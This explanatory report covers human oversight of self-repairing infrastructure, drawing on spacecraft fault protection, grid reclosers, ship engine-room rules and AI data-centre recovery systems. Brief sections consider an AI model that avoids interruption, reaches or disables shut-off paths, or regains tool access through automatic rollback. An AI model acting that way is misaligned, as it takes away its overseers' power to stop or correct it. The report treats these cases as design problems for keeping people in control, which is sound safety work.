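# Human oversight of infrastructure that maintains and repairs itself

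## What self-repairing infrastructure is and what oversight of it consists of

Self-repairing infrastructure is equipment that detects many of its own faults and restores its own service without waiting for a person. Spacecraft have worked this way for decades, and unattended plants on Earth and the large computing sites that train and run AI models do so to varying degrees. The owners of such a facility remain responsible for what it does, but they see only part of its activity, often after the fact. Human oversight consists of the arrangements that let people know what the equipment is doing and override it.

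A small emergency on Voyager 2, a NASA probe launched in 1977, shows why people build machines like this. In January 2020 the probe was due to roll through a full turn to calibrate its magnetic field instrument. According to *Voyager 2 Returns to Normal Operations* (2020), an update from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which built and runs the probe, the commands ran late for reasons that engineers could not explain. The delay left two power-hungry systems on together, and they drew more power than the probe had. Software on board switched off the five science instruments to make up the deficit. Voyager 2 was then 18.5 billion kilometres away and signals took about 17 hours each way, so no human command could have arrived within about 34 hours of the overload. By 28 January engineers had turned off one of the two power-hungry systems and switched the instruments back on. Data collection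 had resumed by 5 February, and JPL reported normal operations on 3 March.

### Faults and spares

A fault is a defect or abnormal condition in a component, whether or not it stops the system from doing its job. A worn bearing is a fault even while the pump still turns. NASA's *Fault Management Handbook* (2012), a draft guide for engineers of science missions, uses "failure" to mean that the system is no longer doing its job properly, and treats the fault as the cause. Fault management consists of the hardware, software and procedures, on site and remote, that detect faults, contain them and restore function.

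Most self-repair depends on redundancy, having more than one way to do the same thing. A spacecraft may carry five reaction wheels, the spinning wheels that turn it, when it needs only three. The backup doesn't have to be identical. A thruster can do the job of a failed wheel, extra bits in a message let the receiver rebuild bits that radiation has flipped, and a computer that produces a suspect result can return to a saved state and run the calculation again. According to the handbook, identical copies protect against a random breakdown in one of them but not against a design flaw they all share.

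### Once round the loop

Fault management is a loop of detecting, isolating, responding to and reporting faults. Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* works through a case in which one of the three generators on Cassini, the probe that orbited Saturn, short-circuits.

A monitor detects faults by comparing a measurement, in this case voltage, with a limit. Because a passing disturbance could cause a single low reading, the monitor reports a fault only when the voltage has stayed below the limit for a set time. Waiting reduces false alarms but uses up time that the spacecraft may need.

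The next step is isolation, a term engineers use both for locating a fault and for keeping its damage from spreading. NASA's handbook uses it only for the first and calls the second "containment". Cassini's design does both, starting with a crude form of containment. The power system disconnects all three generators from one another, sheds every non-essential load, steadies the voltage and powers up the essential equipment, including the main computer. The computer then examines the generators one by one and reconnects those that work.

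A response is the preset or chosen action taken when a monitor reports a fault. Shedding the loads and reconnecting the good generators are both responses. They are also local repairs, because the facility carries them out without asking a person first. The sequence ends in safe mode, a reduced state in which the system protects itself, stops non-essential work and waits for human commands. NASA's handbook describes this as a change of goal, in which the spacecraft stops collecting scientific data and its software works only to keep it functioning and in contact.

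The machine's last step is to report what happened. Cassini's power system sets flags to notify the main computer, and an error log goes to Earth. Morgan requires the log to hold enough detail for engineers to reconstruct the order in which the faults and responses occurred. The next step is escalation, which means handing the fault over to people for diagnosis, approval or action. On JPL spacecraft, the rule is that people diagnose the fault and manage the return to normal operations, even when the machine has made the urgent repair.

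A system can therefore repair itself well before its operators understand what went wrong. JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause* (2026) describes how NASA's antennas found no signal from Voyager 1 during two scheduled contacts, on 18 and 19 October 2026. The signal came back on 20 October, before the team had sent any troubleshooting commands. Engineers learned afterwards that one group of thrusters had gone offline and that the backups had taken over, as the software is designed to make them do. Nine days later, the engineers were still looking for the cause.

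All of this is a race. A fault's effects spread, and at some point they do harm that nobody can reverse. NASA's handbook calls the interval before that point the time to criticality, and its test for any repair mechanism amounts to a sum:

time to detect + time to isolate + time to decide + time to respond < time to criticality

When a person does any of these jobs, the sum must include that person's delays and the travel time of the signals. Morgan describes a possible fault on Cassini that no human could correct in time. If a certain valve failed to close after a routine pressure increase, the tanks could reach a catastrophic pressure before the first abnormal reading got to Earth, more than an hour away. Slow faults can be as bad. The handbook warns that a small propellant leak may drain the tank before it trips any monitor, whereas a large leak, the textbook worst case, is easy to detect.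 NASA's *HR-37*, a requirement on recovery from potentially catastrophic faults, states that engineers cannot detect or isolate every such fault in time. Where recovery is impossible, it calls for isolation alone to be enough to prevent the catastrophe.

### Three places that are hard to reach

For spacecraft, the obstacles are distance and cost. Voyager 1 reached one light-day from Earth in November 2026, and Foust (2026), in *Light-day journey*, quotes its project manager, Suzanne Dodd: "It takes two days to diagnose anything with a spacecraft". Morgan adds that time on NASA's big antennas is expensive, as is staffing a control room around the clock. According to NASA's handbook, a small, cheap mission may save money over its life by automating enough to run "lights out", with nobody at the desk.

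That second motive, the cost of staffing, is why some plants on Earth are unattended, such as ships' engine rooms at night, electrical substations and offshore platforms. People can reach them within minutes or by the next helicopter, but the owner has decided not to pay for someone to be there all the time. These plants also show why it helps to separate automation from autonomy, as the handbook does. Automation concerns whether a machine or a person performs a function, and autonomy concerns where the decision is made. A circuit breaker that recloses itself after a lightning strike is automated, and it decides on the spot. If a program in a distant control room orders it to reclose, the job is just as automatic, but the authority stays in the control room, where people can intervene.

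AI data centres have road access, staff and excellent communications, but their repairs are too fast and too numerous for people to follow every one. One training job can occupy many thousands of chips at once, so some component is often failing, and software can restart the job from a saved state before an engineer has read the alert.

The spacecraft record is the fullest of the three, but not all of it applies to data centres. A deep-space probe acts alone because signals from its operators take hours to arrive, whereas a data centre's owner has largely chosen the delay and could pay to shorten it. Cassini's responses were also fixed lists that engineers had written and could read through in advance, while the program that picks the repair at a data centre may itself be an AI model.

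### Four powers

Human oversight of any of these facilities consists of four powers: to be told about the system, to inspect it, to stop it, and to change it.

Being told means that people learn of faults and repairs without having to ask. Good engineering can weaken this power. In a common arrangement, three computers run the same calculation and the system uses the majority answer, so a broken computer has no visible effect on the output. NASA's handbook calls this masking. The designer decides whether the mechanism still reports the faults it hides, which the handbook says it may "possibly" do.

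Being able to look means that people can inspect the system when and where they choose. They see only measurements of its state, and a failed sensor can corrupt those, so being able to look also requires a second, independent measurement.

People can stop the system if they can halt its work and the work stays halted. They can change it if they can alter its settings, its software and the rules it follows when making repairs. JPL's operators, for instance, can enable or disable individual monitors and responses in flight. Stopping and changing need separate entries because an emergency button lets people stop a system without letting them change it.

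People can keep one of these powers over a facility and lose another. JPL's *NASA Contacts Voyager 2 Using Upgraded Deep Space Network Dish* (2020) describes how, from mid-March to late October 2020, the team received health reports and science data from Voyager 2 but could send it nothing. The spacecraft was working, but the only antenna in the world able to command it, a 70-metre dish in Canberra, was out of service for an upgrade. For seven months, people were still told about the probe's condition and could look at whatever it transmitted, but they could not stop or change it. Under a principle in NASA's handbook, the boundary of a system should include everything that detects and responds to failures, including operators and ground equipment. Designers often leave the operators out. An audit of people's ability to stop Voyager 2 that examined only the spacecraft would have missed its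 dependence on the dish. NASA took the dish out of service again for most of the period from May 2025 to February 2026, by which time neither Voyager could receive commands from any other antenna.

Operators can also lose almost all view of a machine they can still command, as happened with Voyager 1. NASA's *Engineers Working to Resolve Issue With Voyager 1 Computer* (2023) reported that the probe was receiving and executing commands while a computer fault kept all science and engineering data from reaching Earth. Something similar began in November 2026. NASA's *Voyager 1 Engineers Analyze Data Issue, Ready to Confirm Light-day* (2026) says that the team noticed on 14 November that data had stopped, and Foust describes the remaining signal as a bare carrier, a radio tone with no information encoded in it.

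An episode from October 2024 is more troubling for a designer because the repair mechanism itself seems to have taken away the overseers' ability to see the system's condition. Voyager 1 switched off its main radio transmitter and turned on a much weaker one. NASA tentatively attributed the shut-off to the probe's fault protection and expected that finding the underlying trigger could take days or weeks. The weaker signal could not carry the engineering data the team would have wanted for that search, as NASA explained after people turned the main transmitter back on the following month. The shut-off may have been a sensible response for the power supply, even though it deprived the team of that data.

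People can also lose the ability to monitor a system and the ability to command it at the same time. JPL's *NASA Mission Update Voyager 2 Communications Pause* describes a period when the probe could neither receive commands nor send data back to Earth. According to the notice, engineers had long before set up the probe to reset its orientation several times a year to point its antenna at Earth, and the next reset was due on 15 October.

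### When a stop looks like a fault

The central difficulty in overseeing such facilities is that a mechanism for keeping a system running can treat a human stop as a fault and undo it, even when every component works as designed. Many computer systems use a heartbeat, a regular signal that a program sends while it is running. If an operator halts a program on one server, its heartbeat stops. The monitor detects only the missing signal, which a crash would also cause, so it reports a fault and the automatic response restarts the program, perhaps on another machine.

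Spacecraft have a version of this. Morgan describes a timer that counts down, usually from several days, and resets whenever a command arrives from Earth. If it reaches zero, the software treats the probe as unable to receive commands and switches radio equipment until one gets through. The design serves oversight because its purpose is to restore human contact, but the software would respond the same way if the receiver worked and the team had chosen not to send commands.

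Repair software needs a way to register that a halt was deliberate, and a rule for what happens next. JPL's designers already make such choices for halts that the fault protection itself imposes. When fault protection cancels an ordinary sequence of commands, the sequence stays cancelled. A critical event is a short period, such as entering orbit, when finishing the task takes priority over safety, and its sequence resumes automatically once the fault response is over. A human stop needs at least to stay in effect as a cancelled ordinary sequence does, and preferably to be latched so that only a person can release it.

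### Faults and opponents

The problems described so far can arise even in simple systems. A restart script a few lines long can undo a stop. A different problem arises if the system is capable enough to act against the stop.

An opposing system differs from a fault in that its behaviour depends on the safeguards around it. A cracked seal leaks at the same rate wherever engineers have put the pressure sensor, but an AI model with access to a site's management software might pursue its task in ways that avoid whatever would interrupt it. The system need not have malice or any inner life to do this.

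Engineers designed fault management to handle faults, not attacks. Morgan lists several of its working assumptions, including that only one fault occurs at a time, that no other occurs until the response to the first is complete, and that any further alarms in the meantime are symptoms of the first fault. Requirements usually exclude sabotage, design errors and operator mistakes, although designers may cover them where practical. These assumptions are reasonable for equipment failures, such as a faulty valve, but an opponent could quickly violate all of them. In a passage that isn't about opponents, NASA's handbook notes that fault tolerance holds only for a stated number of independent causes of stated types, and that claiming it without naming the types is "potentially dangerous".

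How much a second shut-off path improves reliability depends heavily on whether the two paths fail independently. Suppose a site has two paths and each fails once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million attempts. If a shared design flaw also disables both once in 10,000 attempts, the stop becomes about a hundred times less reliable, though each path tests almost as well as before. Component failure rates don't measure whether the system can reach both paths or would disable them if it could, so the owner can't use this calculation to judge whether a stop would work against a system that opposes it and can reach both.

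Some of the older practice still applies. The handbook advises engineers to protect important functions without first listing every possible threat, because nobody can make a complete list for a complex system. A detector that looks only for departures from normal operation works without a theory of their cause. It would catch some of what an opposing system did, but much less if that system could also write the measurements the detector uses.

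## Deciding which faults the machine repairs and which go to people

Engineers have to divide repairs between the machine and its operators before a facility starts work, because some faults leave no time to decide who should handle them. JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995), a guide based on the Voyager, Magellan, Galileo and Cassini spacecraft, limits automatic onboard protection to faults that need action within two weeks of detection or for which a response from the ground is infeasible or impractical. People handle the recovery from every other fault. Even when the automatic protection responds, people diagnose the fault and restore normal operation.

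Under this rule, people handle a fault unless there is a reason to automate the response. JPL also requires automatic responses to leave the spacecraft safe and able to receive commands for at least two weeks. People therefore handle faults that can wait two weeks, and the machine responds to more urgent ones by putting the spacecraft into a condition where it can wait that long. Except during a critical event, this gives engineers about two weeks to work out what happened.

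The figure suits spacecraft that contact Earth only occasionally. A later set of design rules, JPL (2025), ties the duration of the safe state to the interval between planned contacts. It gives 14 days as a typical duration, which can vary with the project and mission phase. One missed contact shouldn't become an emergency. The owner of a plant on Earth can work out a figure in the same way, from how often people check the plant and how long they need to fix it, and will probably get hours rather than weeks.

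Even on Cassini, two weeks turned out to be too long. Morgan (2011), in *Resolving the Difficulties Encountered by JPL Interplanetary Robotic Spacecraft in Flight*, explains that after the probe reached Saturn in 2004, it needed three course corrections on every loop, and a slow recovery could have made it lose its planned route. So that they could recover the probe faster, the engineers added a response that switched it to its large antenna one hour after safe mode began. Cassini then sent data at 1,896 bits per second instead of 5, and received commands at about 250 instead of about 8. When people are too slow to handle a fault, a designer can often improve their data or access before giving the repair to the machine.

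### Time to harm and time to respond

The two-week rule is a special case of the race between repair and harm, with people making the repair. They can take a fault if

time to harm > time for people to respond

The right-hand side covers everything from the first abnormal reading until the remedy has worked. The left-hand side depends on what counts as harm. NASA's handbook counts the irrevocable loss of any system objective, and the owner chooses the objectives. If the owner of a computing site has promised to finish a training job by Friday, an hour's stoppage on Thursday night may be critical, but the same fault could wait until morning if the owner has promised only to keep the saved state intact.

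The valve fault in Cassini's fuel tanks is an extreme case because it could turn catastrophic before any warning reached Earth. At Saturn a signal took about three hours to go to Earth and back, so even a larger, better-trained team that diagnosed the fault instantly would have responded too late. Cassini therefore carried its own protection against excess tank pressure. Near Earth, radio signals arrive almost instantly, so whether people can respond in time depends mainly on whether anyone is watching.

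Engineers still had a part in protecting Cassini's propellant tanks after the machine took over the job. Bajwa recounts in *Leverage Points for Systems Health Management of Autonomous Systems* that when Cassini first pressurised the tanks, a month after launch, the main regulator leaked badly enough to force a redesign of the fault protection. The original limits were based on assumptions about how the hardware could fail, and it failed in another way. Without people checking it, the automatic protection would have kept applying the wrong limits.

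When a designer assigns a fault to operators, someone must be on duty, trained and equipped to handle it. NASA's handbook points out that every safe-mode case implicitly requires the operations team to be able to diagnose it and recover. If nobody reads alerts overnight, the response time for a fault at night includes the wait until morning.

The comparison also holds only if the person is free. An illustrative site might have 200 faults a day, each needing 15 minutes of an engineer's attention. That is 50 hours of work a day, but two engineers on duty around the clock can supply only 48, so the backlog grows even if each fault alone could have waited. In JPL's terms, a human response has become impractical. At a large data centre, this is a more likely reason for automatic repair than a fault that develops too fast for a person to respond, but it is also a weaker reason because the owner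 could put a third engineer on duty.

Bajwa considers it acceptable to design no response, automatic or human, to a spacecraft failure that is very unlikely or very mild. Most spacecraft at least send down simple measurements of their condition. The stronger responses are, in order, notifying operators of an event, entering safe mode automatically, recovering by direct command from the ground, uploading a new sequence of commands and, if that fails too, loading new flight software.

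### Limits, filters and second opinions

Once a repair is assigned to the machine, the designer has to choose how readily the machine starts it, beginning with the limit at which each monitor triggers a response. JPL's 2025 rules call for a response when performance is "unacceptable", meaning that it immediately threatens the spacecraft or its mission, and not merely when it is unexpected or out of specification. A limit too close to normal behaviour causes false alarms, while one too far from it delays the response until damage has begun.

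Bajwa recommends at least two bands of limits for each measurement, yellow and red. A designer could use the yellow band to alert people and the red band to start the repair, so that people learn of a slow drift in time to act. JPL's 1995 and 2025 rules recommend recording how close each monitor has come to tripping. Engineers can then correct a badly chosen limit before it causes a false alarm.

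A monitor can wait for several bad readings in a row before it reports a fault. Engineers call this a persistence filter. Morgan explains that the filter screens out brief disturbances and can also allow for the time that hardware takes to turn on or let another monitor detect the fault first. Suppose a sensor is read once a second and gives a false reading once in 1,000 times, at random. A monitor that acts on one bad reading will raise a false alarm about every 17 minutes. Waiting for three in a row reduces this to about once in 32 years and delays the response to a real fault by only two seconds.

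That improvement depends on the errors being independent, and often they aren't. A stuck sensor gives the same wrong reading every time, so it will pass any persistence filter. Noise can also last longer than the designer expected. Bajwa notes that the Kepler space telescope went into safe mode several times because of false alarms from sensor noise.

When a faulty sensor could trigger a severe response by mistake, JPL therefore requires two independent detections to agree before the response starts. The 1995 guide's examples of severe responses are losing the downlink (the signal to Earth), swapping hardware irreversibly, using up a large share of a consumable such as propellant, and cancelling a critical sequence. Losing the downlink may be reversible, but it counts as severe because people would lose the data they need to discover the mistake. Requiring agreement also makes the system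 miss more real faults. If each detector independently misses one real fault in 100, the pair will fail to agree on about one in 50.

The guide also calls for several levels of response where possible, with the mildest first. A controller might restart a program, then the computer it runs on, then switch to a spare computer, trying each step only if the previous one failed. Mild steps cause little disruption if the diagnosis was wrong, but they take time, so the designer has to check that the whole sequence fits within the time to harm. The 2025 rules require the response to finish before the hazard would have occurred.

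False alarms will still happen. In 1995 JPL required that a response triggered by a false alarm not endanger the spacecraft, but made this only a goal during critical events. The 2025 rules drop the exception and apply "at all times throughout the mission", as a requirement for the more important missions and as guidance for the rest. A designer who follows them has to consider what each automatic repair would do to a healthy system. The rules also let operators lock a setting so that the software can't change it back.

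### Cassini's 192 switches

During the flight, Cassini's engineers assigned one new kind of repair to the machine. A cosmic ray could make one of the probe's 192 electronic power switches register an excessive current that wasn't there and go into a "tripped" state. Morgan describes the effects as anything from benign to serious, depending on what the switch controlled. In May 2005 the team briefly lost contact with the probe after a trip on an oscillator in the radio system. Another trip, in September 2007, cut power to an amplifier in the radio transmitter. According to *Update on Cassini's safing situation* (Lakdawalla, 2007), Cassini went into safe mode minutes after it had started sending back data from its flyby of the moon Iapetus. Its fault protection had to switch to a spare amplifier.

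The engineers could not stop cosmic rays from tripping the switches, so they wrote software to deal with the trips. It checks one switch a second and acts if it finds the same switch tripped on three consecutive passes. A full pass takes 192 seconds, so the third detection comes between 384 seconds after the trip, if the switch trips just before its check, and 576 seconds (just under ten minutes), if it trips just after.

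The action depends on what the switch powers. For an instrument that measured charged particles, the software records the event, commands the switch off and turns on a replacement heater to keep the instrument from getting too cold. Ten minutes is a long time for a computer to respond, but a command from Earth would take much longer. The engineers presumably judged that the equipment could go without power for that long, and used the time to make false alarms less likely.

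This was a good candidate for automation because people had already seen the fault several times, knew its cause, and could write down the right action for each switch. Cassini had recorded 33 trips by the time Morgan was writing. In a data centre, people can likewise handle a new kind of fault until they understand it, then give the machine a fixed remedy. An AI model that chooses its own repairs can skip that stage and act on a fault that no person has diagnosed.

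Experience matters because designers are poor at predicting which faults will occur. Morgan lists the causes of all six of Cassini's entries into safe mode up to 2010:

- a backup star tracker out of alignment with the main one
- an overly sensitive setting in the attitude control software
- two mistakes by operators in command sequences
- two cosmic-ray hits, one on the amplifier's switch and one that corrupted a command

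None of the six cases began with a part wearing out. Operator errors caused two of them. JPL's designers are not required to protect against such errors, but the general-purpose response handled them anyway. Any list that assigns faults to the machine or to people needs an entry for faults that nobody anticipated.

### Writing the division down

Parker Solar Probe, which NASA launched in August 2018 to fly through the Sun's outer atmosphere, shows how a team can record all these decisions. The probe is out of contact with Earth during many of its close passes, and when it is closer to the Sun than 0.7 times the Earth–Sun distance, its heat shield must shade nearly everything else on board. *Integrating Reliability Engineering with Fault Management to Create Resilient Space Systems* (Jones, Fretz and colleagues, 2019) describes how the engineers started from a failure modes and effects analysis,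 a standard table with a row for each way a part can fail. The usual columns cover causes, effects and severity. The team added columns on detection and response, which amount to five questions.

| Question about each failure | Possible entries |
|---|---|
| Does a monitor look for it? | Active: yes. Passive: it is detectable, but no monitor looks for it specifically. None: the team accepts the risk. |
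| Who can observe it, and from what data? | Hardware, flight software, the autonomy system or the ground |
| How soon? | Time to detect it in the component, and in the whole spacecraft |
| Who responds, and how fast? | The same four candidates, with the delay before the response starts and the time it takes |
| What must people do? | Steps for a contingency plan |

A table like this shows gaps that a general policy would hide. If a failure does harm within an hour but can be observed only from the ground, the row is wrong even if each entry looks sensible alone. The team examined the safeguards in the same way. If a broken safety monitor could let a catastrophic hazard go unnoticed, the team classed the monitor's failure as catastrophic too.

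The engineers then sorted the table by effect, listing everything that could cause each one. One response could now cover many causes, including causes missing from the list. For example, the software can protect a low battery without first diagnosing the cause. The engineers ended up with nine critical conditions, including overheating, a low battery and a long silence from Earth, each of which sends the probe into one of its three safe modes.

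The method analyzes one failure at a time, so it misses failures that happen together, whether by coincidence or from a shared cause. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this serious limitation. The team examined a few pairs, but a table of every pair would be enormous, since 1,000 single failures make nearly 500,000 pairs. Combinations matter more in a facility with many automatic repairs because one repair can set off another.

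### When to stop retrying

Retrying is the simplest automatic repair, but it needs a limit because some faults are permanent. Many faults on a power line are temporary, so circuit breakers disconnect the line, wait briefly and reconnect it. *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, from NERC, the body that oversees the reliability of the North American grid, gives the timing of one such sequence. It began on 10 July 2024, when a lightning arrestor, a device that protects equipment from surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a permanent fault.

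The breakers at each end of the line were set to try reconnecting it three times. Both ends first reconnected together, about half a second after the fault. They tried again about 15 seconds later and once more a minute after that, with the two ends reconnecting about five seconds apart both times. Every attempt fed the fault again, and the protection cut it off within 66 milliseconds each time. After six faults in 82 seconds the line locked out, meaning the automation stopped trying to reconnect it and left it disconnected for people to deal with.

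Three retries may be enough. Suppose that 80% of faults are temporary and that each retry clears a temporary fault 90% of the time. The first retry then works 72% of the time. If it fails, the fault is more likely to be permanent, so the second retry has only a 26% chance of working. The chance falls to 3.5% for a third retry and 0.4% for a fourth. Each failure is evidence that the machine has misdiagnosed the problem, so repeated failure is a reason to escalate to a person.

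Retries can also do harm outside the system that makes them. The six faults caused six voltage dips, which led nearby data centres to switch from the grid to backup power. NERC advises grid operators to consider such losses of demand when they configure automatic reclosing. A retry limit that seems harmless to the line's owner may still allow too many retries for others on the grid.

### Unattended engine rooms

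Ships have had international rules on this division of labour for decades. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Automated Main and Auxiliary Machinery* (1984) reprints amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) that took effect in September of that year. The amendments allow a ship's engine room to be unattended for periods if the arrangements make the ship as safe as one with engineers at their posts. The shipowner also needs documentary evidence that the ship is fit to run that way.

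For any fault that needs attention, an alarm must sound in the machinery control room or at the engine controls. It must also sound in the engineers' public rooms and, through a selector switch, in at least one engineer's cabin. If nobody attends to the alarm within a limited time, the system sounds a general alarm for the engineers. The bridge has a separate alarm for anything the officer on watch must know about or act on. Acknowledging one alarm must not block another, and the visual signal stays on until someone corrects the fault. Many computer alerting systems also specify who receives an alert, but unlike these rules, they don't provide for the case in which the first person doesn't respond.

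According to Riviera's *Engineroom alarms need dedicated standards*, the Institute of Marine Engineering, Science and Technology proposed in January 2026 that the International Maritime Organization consider separate performance standards for engine-room alarms.

The 1984 amendments restrict automatic shutdowns more than alarms. If a serious malfunction presents an immediate danger, the safety system must automatically shut down the affected part of the plant. But the main engines, which drive the ship, may shut down automatically only if continuing to run could lead to serious damage, complete breakdown or explosion, as it might if the supply of lubricating oil failed. A ship that loses propulsion near rocks or in heavy traffic may be in more danger than one with a damaged engine, and the engine's sensors don't detect where the ship is. Where the crew can override an automatic shutdown of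 the main engines, the control must prevent accidental use, and a visible signal must show when the override is on.

Two smaller provisions are worth copying elsewhere. Large marine engines start on compressed air, and the rules limit how many times in a row the automation can try to start one, so that people still have enough air to start it if the automation fails. A low-pressure alarm must also sound while there is still enough air for a start. At a computing site, the equivalent of this reserved air might be spare machines or backup copies that a repair program must never use up.

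The other provision says that if the pumps that remove water from the bottom of a ship start automatically, the ship needs an indicator. It must show when water is coming in faster than the pumps can remove it, or when they are running more often than expected. Each run may be a successful repair, but a pump that starts every ten minutes suggests a growing leak. If a facility reported only failed repairs, the people responsible for the facility would not see this pattern.

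The amendments also require automatic controls to have a manual override that still works if any part of the automatic system fails. In this respect, the marine rules are a better model for data centres than spacecraft design is, because data centre owners, unlike spacecraft designers, can put a person next to the machinery.

### The price of a wrong repair

Time to harm determines whether people can take a fault, but not whether they should, because waiting for them has drawbacks even when it is safe. In November 2010 a cosmic ray corrupted a command sent to Cassini, which switched to its spare computer and went into safe mode. According to JPL's *Engineers Assessing Cassini Spacecraft*, the probe entered safe mode whenever it detected a condition that needed action from its controllers. Engineers doubted that full operations would resume before a flyby of the moon Titan on 11 November,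 nine days after the fault. The team could accept the delay because 53 more Titan flybys were planned.

A simple calculation weighs that kind of cost against the cost of a mistake. The machine should make the repair if

chance of a wrong repair × cost of a wrong repair < hours of waiting × cost per hour

In an illustrative case, a wrong repair costs 200, an engineer takes 1.5 hours to respond, and each hour of waiting costs 4, so waiting costs 6. If the machine gets the repair wrong 5% of the time, the expected cost of letting it act is 10, and the fault should go to a person. At 2%, the expected cost is 4, and the machine should make the repair. The two options cost the same at 3%.

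The calculation so far assumes that engineers never make mistakes, but Cassini's record shows that they do. If the engineer also chooses wrongly 2.5% of the time, a machine with a 5% error rate adds only 2.5 percentage points of risk, or an expected loss of 5. That is less than the 6 for waiting, so local repair becomes a better choice than escalation. An owner who compares the machine with a perfect operator will send too many faults to people.

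A greater difficulty is knowing the error rate. If a repair program has a true error rate of 5% and the owner reviews 50 of its repairs, there is about a 28% chance of finding at most one mistake, which would suggest an error rate of 2% or less. Rare faults, which often matter most, may never occur 50 times. The past rate is also a poor guide if the program has changed since, or if it is an AI model that could behave differently when the stakes or its permissions change.

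The calculation fails for irreversible actions because it relies on the savings from many good repairs to make up for the cost of a mistake. Suppose that a repair has a 0.02% chance of destroying a facility worth 20,000. The expected cost is 4 again, still less than the 6 for waiting, so under the formula the machine should make the repair. Over 1,000 such repairs, the owner would save 6,000 in waiting costs against an average loss of about 4,000. But there is an 18% chance that one of those repairs destroys the facility, and an owner with only one facility would then have no further repairs to make up for the loss.

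Some losses also can't be given a sensible value in the formula. If a repair erases the only record of what went wrong, nobody can tell afterwards how much that record would have been worth. If it cuts off the operators, every later mistake does more harm because they can no longer correct it. Waiting usually keeps options open, but the formula does not include that benefit.

Waiting can also cause irreversible harm, as it would have with Cassini's tanks, so JPL lets its spacecraft take some irreversible actions alone, but only after two independent detections. On Earth, a person can usually provide the second check. The designer can also split the repair so that the machine does only the reversible part immediately. For example, when a storage system detects signs of a failing disk, it can take the disk out of service and copy its data elsewhere within minutes. Before erasing the disk, it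 can stop at an approval gate, a point where software waits for a person's approval.

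## What AI data centres now repair without asking

Software in AI data centres now deals with many of the faults that interrupt training jobs and with a growing share of network faults, often without asking anyone. People still do the physical repairs, although Meta has begun testing robots. In late 2026 the division of work looks roughly like this:

| Layer | Software does alone | People decide | People do by hand |
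|---|---|---|---|
| Training jobs | Finds faults, drops suspect machines, undoes recent code changes, restarts the job | Which code and data to use; what caused unexplained faults | Repair the dropped machines |
| Network and cloud services | Fixes faults in categories that people have approved | High-risk fixes, and the rules the software follows | Replace broken devices and cables |
| Hardware | Tests machines, picks the faulty part and the remedy | Cases the software can't solve | Reseat and replace parts |

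### Training jobs

A large training job runs in step on thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic, so one broken machine can hold up the rest. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteRobust, the system that the company behind TikTok uses to keep such jobs going. In three months, the system identified 38,236 explicit failures, which come with a clear sign such as an error message, and 5,948 implicit failures, in which a job hung or slowed down without such a sign. Engineers interrupted jobs another 9,582 times to change code or data.

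ByteRobust detects an operating-system crash in about 2 seconds, a lost GPU in 10 and a failed network card in 30. Without its inspections, it would detect most of these failures only after a timeout of about ten minutes. Its response depends on how clear the evidence is. If a reading clearly identifies one faulty machine, as with a disk fault, ByteRobust stops the job, evicts the machine and restarts training with a spare. Network links often recover by themselves, so it allows a few alerts before evicting a machine. If the logs link an error to a particular piece of code, it restores an earlier version.

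When a job crashes with no obvious culprit, ByteRobust suspends training and works through four steps:

1. Test the GPUs and the connections between them, and evict any machine that fails.
2. If everything passes, assume the fault was temporary and restart.
3. If the job crashes again, undo the latest code changes and restart.
4. If that doesn't help either, rerun a smaller version of the job on groups of machines to find the bad one.

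The last step finds the faulty machine by testing the machines in two different groupings. With 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, ByteRobust first splits them into six groups of four neighbours and reruns the job on each group. Suppose the group containing machines 12 to 15 fails. ByteRobust then regroups the machines by taking every sixth one, and the group containing 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Only machine 13 was in both failing groups, so it is identified as the faulty one. The method assumes a single bad machine, which Wan and colleagues say is the usual case in silent data corruption, where a chip produces wrong numbers without reporting an error.

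Across 19 large jobs, ByteRobust needed the group search for only 1.2% of failures. It resolved 32.5% by evicting a machine based on the live inspections, 22.7% with a plain restart and 9.2% with a code rollback.

Hangs are harder to diagnose because the job writes nothing to its logs. ByteRobust compares stack traces, which show what part of the program each machine is executing. Most healthy machines will be at the same point, so it treats the others as possibly faulty. It then finds a group of machines that contains them all and evicts the whole group. On a 9,600-GPU job, that can mean removing eight machines when only one or two are faulty.

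JPL would want two independent detections before a severe response, but eviction at ByteDance is a mild one. Evicting eight machines removes less than 1% of the cluster, while finding the exact fault first would leave the rest idle. Engineers can test the evicted machines later and return the good ones. ByteRobust also keeps backup copies of the training state outside the group it might evict, so an eviction doesn't destroy the only copy.

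With ByteRobust, a three-month job using 9,600 GPUs made progress for up to 97% of clock time. The remaining 3% is less than three days. Of the job's 175 recorded incidents, eviction and restart resolved 143 and code rollback resolved 12. The other 20 were changes that engineers had asked for.

### What ByteRobust leaves to engineers

The engineers do the slow work of finding out what went wrong. In one case, ByteRobust evicted six machines after a hang and resumed training. Several days of stress tests then showed that two of the six had defective GPU cores. When rolling back the code fixes a crash, the teams responsible examine the new code while training continues on the old version.

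Operators also have to watch the diagnostic tools. NVIDIA's tool catches only 70% of silent data corruption in ByteDance's clusters, so a machine can pass the test and go on corrupting results. In one case, a diagnostic run removed a limit that someone had set on the GPUs' clock frequency, and training slowed down.

Rollback raises a different problem for oversight because it reverses decisions that people made. ByteRobust treats human error as another source of faults, which is reasonable when the error is a bug in new code. But if engineers change the code to cut off a model's access to a tool, and the job then crashes for an unrelated reason, a rollback could restore that access. The designer can prevent this by marking certain changes so that only a person may undo them.

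ByteRobust applies urgent changes immediately but holds routine ones until the next failure, or for 24 hours by default if nothing fails. A restriction marked as routine might therefore not take effect for a day.

### Faster recovery in 2026

More recently, *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) tries to shorten the restart itself after failures that stop the training program but leave the hardware usable. It keeps the model's current state in memory that persists after the program stops, and has a second copy of the program waiting on the same GPUs. When the first copy fails, the second takes over without reloading an old saved state or repeating lost work. On clusters of up to 72 GPUs, it recovered 3.6 to 6.5 times faster than the best existing methods. A cluster of 131,072 GPUs was only simulated, and there training stayed productive more than 95% of the time even with such a failure every ten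 minutes.

Very large jobs need restarting too often for a person to approve each restart. Kim and colleagues cite a projection that a job on 131,072 GPUs would fail about every 14 minutes. If each recovery took 88 seconds, as one did in their tests of an older method, recovery would take up 10.6% of the job's time. By the same arithmetic, waiting five minutes each time for a person's approval would take up another 36%.

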